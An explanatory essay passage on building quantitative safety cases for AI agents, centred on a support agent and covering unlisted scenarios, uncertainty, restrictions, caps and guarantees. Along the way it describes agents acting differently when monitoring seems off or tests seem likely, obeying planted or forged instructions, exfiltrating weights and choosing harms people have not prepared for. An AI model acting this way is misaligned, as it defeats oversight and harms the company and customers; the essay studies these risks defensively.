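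The developer can test for some conditions directly, by raising the refund limit in a test system, moving its clock forward or telling the agent that monitoring is off. For conditions that nobody has thought of, the safety case needs a separate term: the probability that the agent is waiting for such a condition, multiplied by the harm rate once it arises. If each is one in 1,000, their product is one in a million, which uses up the whole tolerance. The developer can reduce the harm rate with controls that work whatever the agent is trying to do, but has little basis for estimating the probability that the agent is waiting.

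### Deciding what to keep

When the model, tools or users change, the developer can check whether the old evidence for each share and each harm rate in the sum still applies.

| Change | Keep | Estimate again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same tools and users | Shares of sessions; limits that other software enforces | Every harm rate that depends on the model's behaviour |
| New tool | Terms for sessions in which the agent cannot use the tool | All harm rates where it can; the remainder's share and harm rate |
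| New users | Harm rates in uniform scenarios | All shares; the remainder; harm rates in scenarios that mix safe and dangerous sessions |
| New method of attack | Limits that hold whatever the agent does | The number of attempts; the success rate, using the best known method |

Even the terms in the middle column need to be checked after launch. For example, customers may write differently to a new model, which would change the shares.

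The company should start again, with a new list and no credit for past sessions, if a new tool or permission removes a limit on which most of the safety case depends. It should also start again if there is evidence that the agent behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. The same applies if the model, tools and users all change at once, because the developer then can't tell which change caused a difference. The company in the example was planning to change all three together, but it would do better to change the model first, add email a few months later and open the new country last.

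Even a careful release exposes customers to a new agent before there is much evidence about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an approach by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which a company releases a self-driving car in stages and uses the clean record from each stage to justify the next. With the 90% starting belief, the chance that the support agent's first 10,000 sessions are clean is at least 89%. If they are, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is at least 96%. The company could start with a low refund limit and raise it after each stage, but each increase changes the agent's permissions, so the earlier stages provide no evidence about payments above the old limit.

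The record also has to be detailed enough to reuse. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They find that logs which don't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. The support agent's logs should therefore record what the agent tried to do and which safeguard stopped it. Otherwise nobody could tell later how many of the clean sessions would have stayed clean without that safeguard.

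After a single severe harm, this method requires many more clean trials to restore confidence. In one of its scenarios, the number required approaches *b*/(1 − *b*) as the earlier clean record grows, where *b* is the success rate the engineers were aiming for. For a target of one harm in a million sessions, that is 999,999 more clean sessions, or about a year of the company's traffic. This assumes that the agent stays the same. If the developer changes the model to fix the fault, the developer needs new evidence that the fix worked and did not make something else worse.

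## Deployments whose possible situations cannot be listed

The support agent's scenarios are unusually easy to list because it does one job, the company chooses its tools, and separate software can stop it from paying out too much. Even so, its developer has no data on how often unlisted sessions end in severe harm. Other deployments have larger gaps, and for some, nobody could draw up a useful list.

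### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished chances that people can measure from those they cannot. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but the proportion hardly changes from year to year, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight thought most business decisions were too different from one another to group and count. The term "Knightian uncertainty" now describes situations in which people know which events are possible but cannot justify probabilities for them.

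*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems present a deeper problem, which is that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. It calls this radical uncertainty, after a 2020 book by John Kay and Mervyn King.

The support agent's developer faces all of these. The share of refund requests is a known probability, at least for the past, while the success rate of real thieves who plant text is a case of Knightian uncertainty. A fraud manager listing the ways to cheat a support desk in 2015 would have faced radical uncertainty. She would have left out an invoice whose text the clerk obeys, so she would not have assigned it any probability, even a low one.

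The statistician Leonard Savage saw a version of this problem in his own theory of rational choice, set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Taken literally, the theory requires a person to consider every possible state of the world before acting, which Savage thought absurd even for planning a picnic. In practice, people reason about a "small world" that leaves out most of the detail. The developer's list is a small world with seven entries. The list is good if adding the missing detail would hardly change the total, but the developer cannot check that without knowing what is missing.

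### Where the sum breaks down

For the support agent, the step that fails first is the remainder.

For a general chat assistant that has no tools and handles a billion conversations a year, the severe harm might be giving someone decisive help with an attack that kills many people. A few dozen broad topics would cover nearly all conversations, and the developer can count how often each topic comes up. The first problem is estimating how often conversations on each topic give such help. A question about pesticides may come from a farmer or a poisoner, and the two conversations can look the same. If an attack follows, it may happen months later, with nothing to connect it to the assistant.

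To keep the yearly chance of severe harm at 1%, the assistant would need a harm rate of about one in 100 billion conversations. Showing this by counting conversations would take 300 billion of them without severe harm, or 300 years of use. The developer also could not tell which conversations had led to severe harm.

The developer could try splitting the topics until each scenario was uniform, but the list would then grow without end. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what an AI system can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the other software around it. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Better practice would help. Still, the developer of a general assistant can make the list complete or make each scenario uniform, but probably not both.

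For an autonomous research agent, a scenario-based safety case fails at the first step, listing the scenarios, because the agent's own actions create the situations it meets next. Suppose the agent receives a goal and spends several days writing code, running it and using the network. It might install a package, find a password in a log file, or start more copies of itself. If it chooses among ten kinds of action at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Most are harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are not.

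The Good–Turing estimate can show how likely the next run is to be of a new type. If sorters label 1,000 past runs and 600 of them have a type that occurred only once, that chance is about 60%. With a tolerance of one severe harm in a million runs, the developer would then have to show that at most one in 600,000 runs of new types causes severe harm.

### Can an event nobody has thought of have a probability?

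Carpenter and colleagues say that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can say what the possible outcomes are. They cite a standard textbook account of probability, which requires describable events that do not overlap.

Carpenter and colleagues contrast advanced AI with new medicines. A regulator may worry that a drug damages the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. Medicine took over a century to reach that position, by developing shared vocabularies, diagnostic tests and reporting systems. Nothing comparable exists for harms from advanced AI. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues, following the writer Nassim Taleb, call this the Lucretius problem.

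Their objection is strongest when applied to each part of the sum. The developer needs descriptions of the scenarios to know that they do not overlap and can be added together. Sorters need to recognise a scenario's cases to estimate its share. Estimating a harm rate requires knowing roughly what the situation would lead the system to do. None of this is possible for an event nobody has conceived, so any number the developer attaches to it is not an estimate in the ordinary sense. Including that number in the sum makes the total look better informed than it is.

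A Bayesian can reply that the developer does not need to describe every event. "A session ends in severe harm by some route that is not on the list" is a single event, and the developer can usually find out whether it has happened, so someone could bet on it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that not every probability theorist accepts the textbook's requirements, and mention Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as the price at which a person would accept a bet. On this view, the developer can always assign a probability to the remainder by treating it as a catch-all event.

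This reply works for the support agent, where the harm is a payment or a release of records and is easy to recognise whatever caused it. It is weaker for the research agent, because the harm may be of a kind nobody has defined, and then people can't settle the bet until they agree that what happened was bad.

Even for the support agent, the reply shows only that a probability can be assigned, not what its value should be. Suppose two engineers agree that the remainder's share is 3 in 100,000. One thinks that an unlisted session ends in severe harm once in 1,000 times, and the other thinks once in ten. The remainder contributes 0.03 harms per million sessions by the first engineer's estimate and 3 by the second's. Both sets of beliefs obey the rules of probability, but the first figure is well within the tolerance and the second is three times the tolerance.

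Data can narrow this disagreement, but slowly. The developer could freeze the list and monitor the sessions that fall outside it. To bound their harm rate at one in 100, it would need about 300 such sessions without severe harm. At a rate of 3 such sessions per 100,000, collecting 300 would take ten million sessions, or ten years of the company's traffic, and by then the agent and its customers would have changed. The imprecise Dirichlet model doesn't help because it gives a range for the remainder's share of sessions, not for its harm rate.

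The catch-all also makes it hard to learn from unusual events. Suppose refunds to new accounts rise by a third in one week. Under the known causes, such as a sale or a familiar fraud, the probability of such a rise is 1%, and the developer had put the chance that an unknown cause was at work at 5%. Bayes's rule also requires the probability of the rise under an unknown cause, which nobody knows. If it is also 1%, the chance that an unknown cause is at work stays at 5%, but if it is 50%, that chance rises to 72%. The developer has to investigate because it can't calculate the updated chance without this probability.

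### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose deliberately imagining catastrophic events that nobody has thought of yet, rather than concluding that developers should give up on probability. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Events can move only one way, from unimagined to imagined to observed, and waiting for them to happen is slow and harmful.

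In each round, an agency writes a new, detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for past events and publishes the result.

The idea comes from a US government programme on terrorism insurance. One of its exercises describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers have to estimate how much they would lose. This is a good precedent, but it mainly covers losses. A safety case needs an estimate of how often such an event would happen, which is harder to produce.

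For the support agent, a writer might describe a reseller who uploads a spreadsheet with instructions in a hidden column, late on a Friday when few staff are on duty. Suppose the underwriters expect this once in five years, at a cost of $400,000. That adds $80,000 to the expected yearly loss. If the company had only a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario without the exercise, it would otherwise have understated the loss by $60,000 a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues derive the same result in general form:

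average understatement = (1 − chance of noticing the scenario anyway) × yearly frequency × average loss

The result depends heavily on the underwriters' loss estimates. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in these estimates but assume that the errors average out to zero. They admit that estimates for an event that has not happened cannot be checked against reality. If underwriters consistently overestimate losses by a factor of ten, a company that does the exercise could end up further from the truth than one that does not.

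The stories are also too detailed to use as written. A story about a particular reseller on a particular Friday has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. Before the developer can add it to the sum, someone has to widen it into a class, such as "instructions hidden in uploaded files", and check that the class does not overlap with another row. The underwriters' estimate has to be for the whole class.

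Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters is still a good idea. The writers can be as alarming as they like because they don't have to defend a probability, and the underwriters can assign a frightening scenario a very low one. This guards against both complacency and exaggeration. A company could copy it cheaply by having its fraud team write scenarios and its finance team estimate their probabilities.

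The stories may be most useful for preventing failures, which requires no probabilities. Once somebody has thought of the hidden column, the company can have its software delete hidden columns. Carpenter and colleagues call this mitigation and count it among the benefits, though most of their mathematics concerns better estimates.

None of this bounds the events that nobody has imagined. Their estimate leaves those events out, and they warn that people who have spent months inventing catastrophes may become overconfident about what is left. They also warn that a misaligned AI system might learn which harms people have prepared for and choose a different one, a problem that terrorism insurers do not have. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, but this would make it harder for companies to share their findings.

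### When somebody finds a new possibility

Ordinary Bayesian updating is a rule for changing beliefs when people learn that something on their list is true, but it doesn't cover adding an entry to the list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for that, known as reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If planted text seemed twice as likely as a stolen password before the discovery, it should still seem twice as likely afterwards.

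The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. For example, suppose the support agent's developer discovers that the agent treats any text laid out like an internal staff note as an instruction from staff, and that customers can forge such notes. The table treats the allowances from the completed case as the developer's best guesses. All figures are severe harms per 10 million sessions.

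| Row | Before the discovery | New row taken out of the remainder | New row added on top | New row added and old arguments rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planted text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Account questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Forged staff notes | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remainder | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 12 | 17 |

Account questions had a zero because of read-only access and a limit on records. If a staff note can lift that limit, old notes in customers' files could also lift it during ordinary account questions. A rule that preserves the old ratios keeps the zero, since zero times anything is zero, even though the discovery has removed the reason for it. After finding a new route, the developer should therefore reread the argument for every existing row as well as adding a new one.

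Reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle what to do with the remainder either. Taking the new row out of the remainder is reasonable only if the remainder's original figure had good support, and here it had none. The step seems logical because forged notes were in the remainder all along, but a developer who always takes it can fit every unpleasant surprise within the old total until the remainder reaches zero.

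A discovery also gives some evidence about how many more there will be. Suppose the developer expected one new dangerous route every five years, and gave that estimate the same weight as five years of observation with one discovery. It then finds two routes within a month. A standard calculation divides the three discoveries, including the assumed one, by five years and one month. The result is about 0.6 a year, three times the original rate. The remainder should probably grow after such a month, even though it no longer includes the two routes just found.

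### When the argument itself is wrong

All the figures so far assume that the safety case contains no serious mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of a particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, as their main example. When an argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability it arrives at. The full calculation is

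P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the support agent's safety case has a serious flaw, and that 1% of sessions would end in severe harm if it did. The second term is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the tolerance. Even if the developer collected another ten million clean tests and reduced the first term to nearly nothing, the total would still be ten times too high.

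A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic, since even the careful team that forecast ChatGPT's behaviour had to correct a figure it had copied wrongly. Flaws can also lie in the assumptions, and the support agent's case assumes a good deal about how thieves behave. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model never reflects reality perfectly, especially when it includes assumptions about how people behave.

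The 1% is easier to dispute. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and many flaws would change the harm rate only slightly. A copying error might double it, for example, whereas a payment limit that does not work could raise it enormously. The developer should therefore consider each kind of flaw separately and ask how much it could raise the harm rate.

A second argument that rests on different facts would help. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 1% harm rate, this adds only one in 100 million to the probability of harm. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, perhaps because both rely on the customer record, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. This adds one in a million to the probability of harm,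 which is the whole tolerance.

### An attempt to measure confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an attempt to put numbers on such doubts, using a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. The piece claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim has three parts: detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five, and switching the model off within one more. Including the reasoning that connects these parts, the piece has seven elements that could be wrong.

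For illustration, the three parts received probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the connecting steps received their own. One method multiplies all seven probabilities to get a confidence of about 20%. It assumes that the elements are independent, which is doubtful when all three parts rely on the same team and budget. The other method adds up the doubts about each element and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower bound on confidence that holds whether or not the elements are independent, but here the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the bound was zero.

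Reaching 95% confidence in the seven-day claim by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each element. A full safety case has many more elements. If it had 50 of equal strength, each would need about 99.9% confidence, and many of them are judgements about the future that nobody could defend to that precision.

The methods can also penalise careful work. If a developer replaces one vague step at 90% with five well-explained steps at 97% each, the product falls to 86%, even though the argument has probably improved. The framework behind these methods lets people adjust the result by hand in such cases, but this brings back the subjectivity that the numbers were supposed to reduce.

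The researchers also asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections were to hold. The panel gave a 71% probability to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19% to the objection that a model might scheme and get past fine-tuning. Ten runs produced similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that others could repeat the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the same models can make the same mistake ten times. The panel was better calibrated than a human forecasting site on a selected set of past questions, but probably few of those questions were much like predicting whether monitoring will miss a new kind of attack.

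Nobody can test for an unknown kind of attack in advance, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. The monitoring might miss such an attack, and the framework requires a risk assessment of that possibility. But the assessment requires someone to foresee the unknown attack, so the reasoning is circular. The researchers suggest arguing for resilience instead, meaning that the damage would be survivable even if nobody foresaw the attack.

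They conclude that the numbers are better used for comparisons than trusted as absolute values, which seems right. In their example, raising the confidence in one-day detection from 60% to 90% would increase the product by half, while raising the confidence in the shutdown from 80% to 90% would increase it by only an eighth. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and that advice could still be right even if the other inputs had fairly large errors.

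### Restricting the deployment until the list is true

A developer who cannot list every situation can restrict the deployment to the situations on the list. Suppose the support agent's customers have to choose one of five requests from a menu and enter an order number, with no free text or attachments. A person handles everything else. The list of requests is then complete because the software accepts no others. Feakins and colleagues make a similar argument about aircraft, which they say are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made during development, not because testers saw no crashes.

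A softer version keeps free text but uses a filter to send unusual sessions to staff. If at most one in 100 unlisted sessions gets past the filter, the remainder falls from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million. That is within its allowance in the completed case even if every such session ends in severe harm. But if the filter is another language model, the developer has to estimate how often it fails on situations nobody has described, which is the original problem.

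Restricting a system in this way makes it less useful, and a general chat assistant would no longer be general. If the filter sends 5% of sessions to staff at ten minutes each, the company also needs about five more full-time people. A research agent could work with a short list of approved websites, but an agent that can send requests to any outside site can put information in those requests. Such restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its agent contacted an outside chatbot.

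The reviewer should find out what enforces the restriction, and whether the agent, a customer or a hurried engineer could loosen it. They should also ask to see any fields that still contain free text, such as a customer's name or delivery instructions.

### Capping the damage

A cap on losses works without a list of situations, but it has to cover all sessions together, because a thief can make thousands of small claims. Suppose the payment system allows at most $5,000 a day in redirected refunds across all customers, and the company counts a loss of $100,000 as severe. A thief taking the maximum every day would need 20 days to cause a severe loss. If staff check the payments every week, he can take about $35,000 before they notice.

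Delays for honest customers would cost little money here, because the company handles only about three redirected refunds a day. But the cap would create a new kind of attack, because a thief could use it up every morning and block everyone else's refunds.

Caps suit harms that build up over time. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the research agent can send out only a gigabyte a day, copying them out would take nearly three years. But a gigabyte is more than enough for the commands needed to break into another company's server. Harm from a chat assistant is even harder to limit with a cap, because an attacker may need only one answer.

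A reviewer should mainly ask what the worst possible use of the cap would be and whether it would fall short of the severe harm. They should also ask whether the cap applies to all sessions, accounts and copies of the agent combined, and how often managers have raised the cap.

### Guarantees for the worst outcomes, probabilities for the rest

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine deterministic guarantees that unacceptable events cannot happen under stated conditions with probabilistic estimates of other risks.

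The paper recommends the same combination for AI but notes that developers have little basis for guaranteeing anything about what the model itself will do. Engineers specify an aircraft's parts, whereas training produces an AI model's behaviour in ways that its developers cannot fully explain. The paper calls for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, most guarantees have to come from the ordinary software and hardware around the model.

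The support agent's developer could build the database so that the agent's account cannot retrieve more than 50 records a day, and require keys from two staff members for any payment above $500. These rules would hold even in situations nobody has imagined. The developer could then use the sum for lesser harms, such as small refunds to the wrong people, which are frequent enough to measure.

The guarantee holds only if its conditions hold. Someone may steal both keys, or the code that counts the records may have a bug, so this argument could be flawed too. The main advantage is that 200 lines of payment code are easier to examine than a neural network. The drawbacks are engineering time and rigidity, since a customer with a genuine claim for $600 has to wait for two people.

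Some outcomes don't allow a guarantee of this kind. A program can check that no payment exceeds $500, but it can't check that a system gives no decisive help with an attack. For the research agent, the clearest guarantee comes from running it on a machine with no network connection, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. A reviewer should ask the developer to state each guarantee in one sentence, list every condition it depends on, and name who has checked them.

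### Giving a range, or no number

If the remainder's harm rate is unknown, the developer can report how the total rate depends on it. In the completed case, the listed rows contribute at most 0.7 severe harms per million sessions, and the remainder makes up at most 30 sessions per million.

| Harm rate assumed for unlisted sessions | Upper bound on severe harms per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
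| 1 in 10 | 3.7 |
| Every session | 30.7 |

Reporting the range is more honest than choosing the first row and reporting 1.0. It also shows the board that it must decide whether to believe that at least 99 in 100 unlisted sessions end without severe harm. But a wide range may not help anyone decide, and a busy reader may pick a figure from the middle. The reviewer should ask whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range and, if not, what evidence would rule out one of them.

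Because 60% of the research agent's runs fall outside the list, the same calculation gives a range from almost zero to more than 60%. The developer would do better not to give a total. It can still report numbers for what it can measure, such as how often the agent tries to use a password it was not given.

A safety case without a total risk estimate needs other support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says that direct measurements can support an argument when uncertainty is low, but that the argument may have to rest on structural and theoretical grounds when uncertainty is very high. For the research agent, a structural argument might be that it holds no passwords to outside systems and that a separate machine can cut its connection. The paper also asks decision-makers to write down what they do not understand about the system and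 whether it matters. It judges their understanding by whether they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

If a developer does not give a numerical risk estimate, nobody can compare the safety case with a risk tolerance. A developer under pressure to release a product may prefer the term "acceptable risk" because it can mean almost anything. The reviewer should therefore ask for commitments that could turn out to be wrong, including what the developer expects the agent to do in its first month and what observations would lead the developer to switch it off. If the developer cannot specify those observations, it has no way to learn from the deployment that the safety case has failed, and the reviewer should not approve the case.
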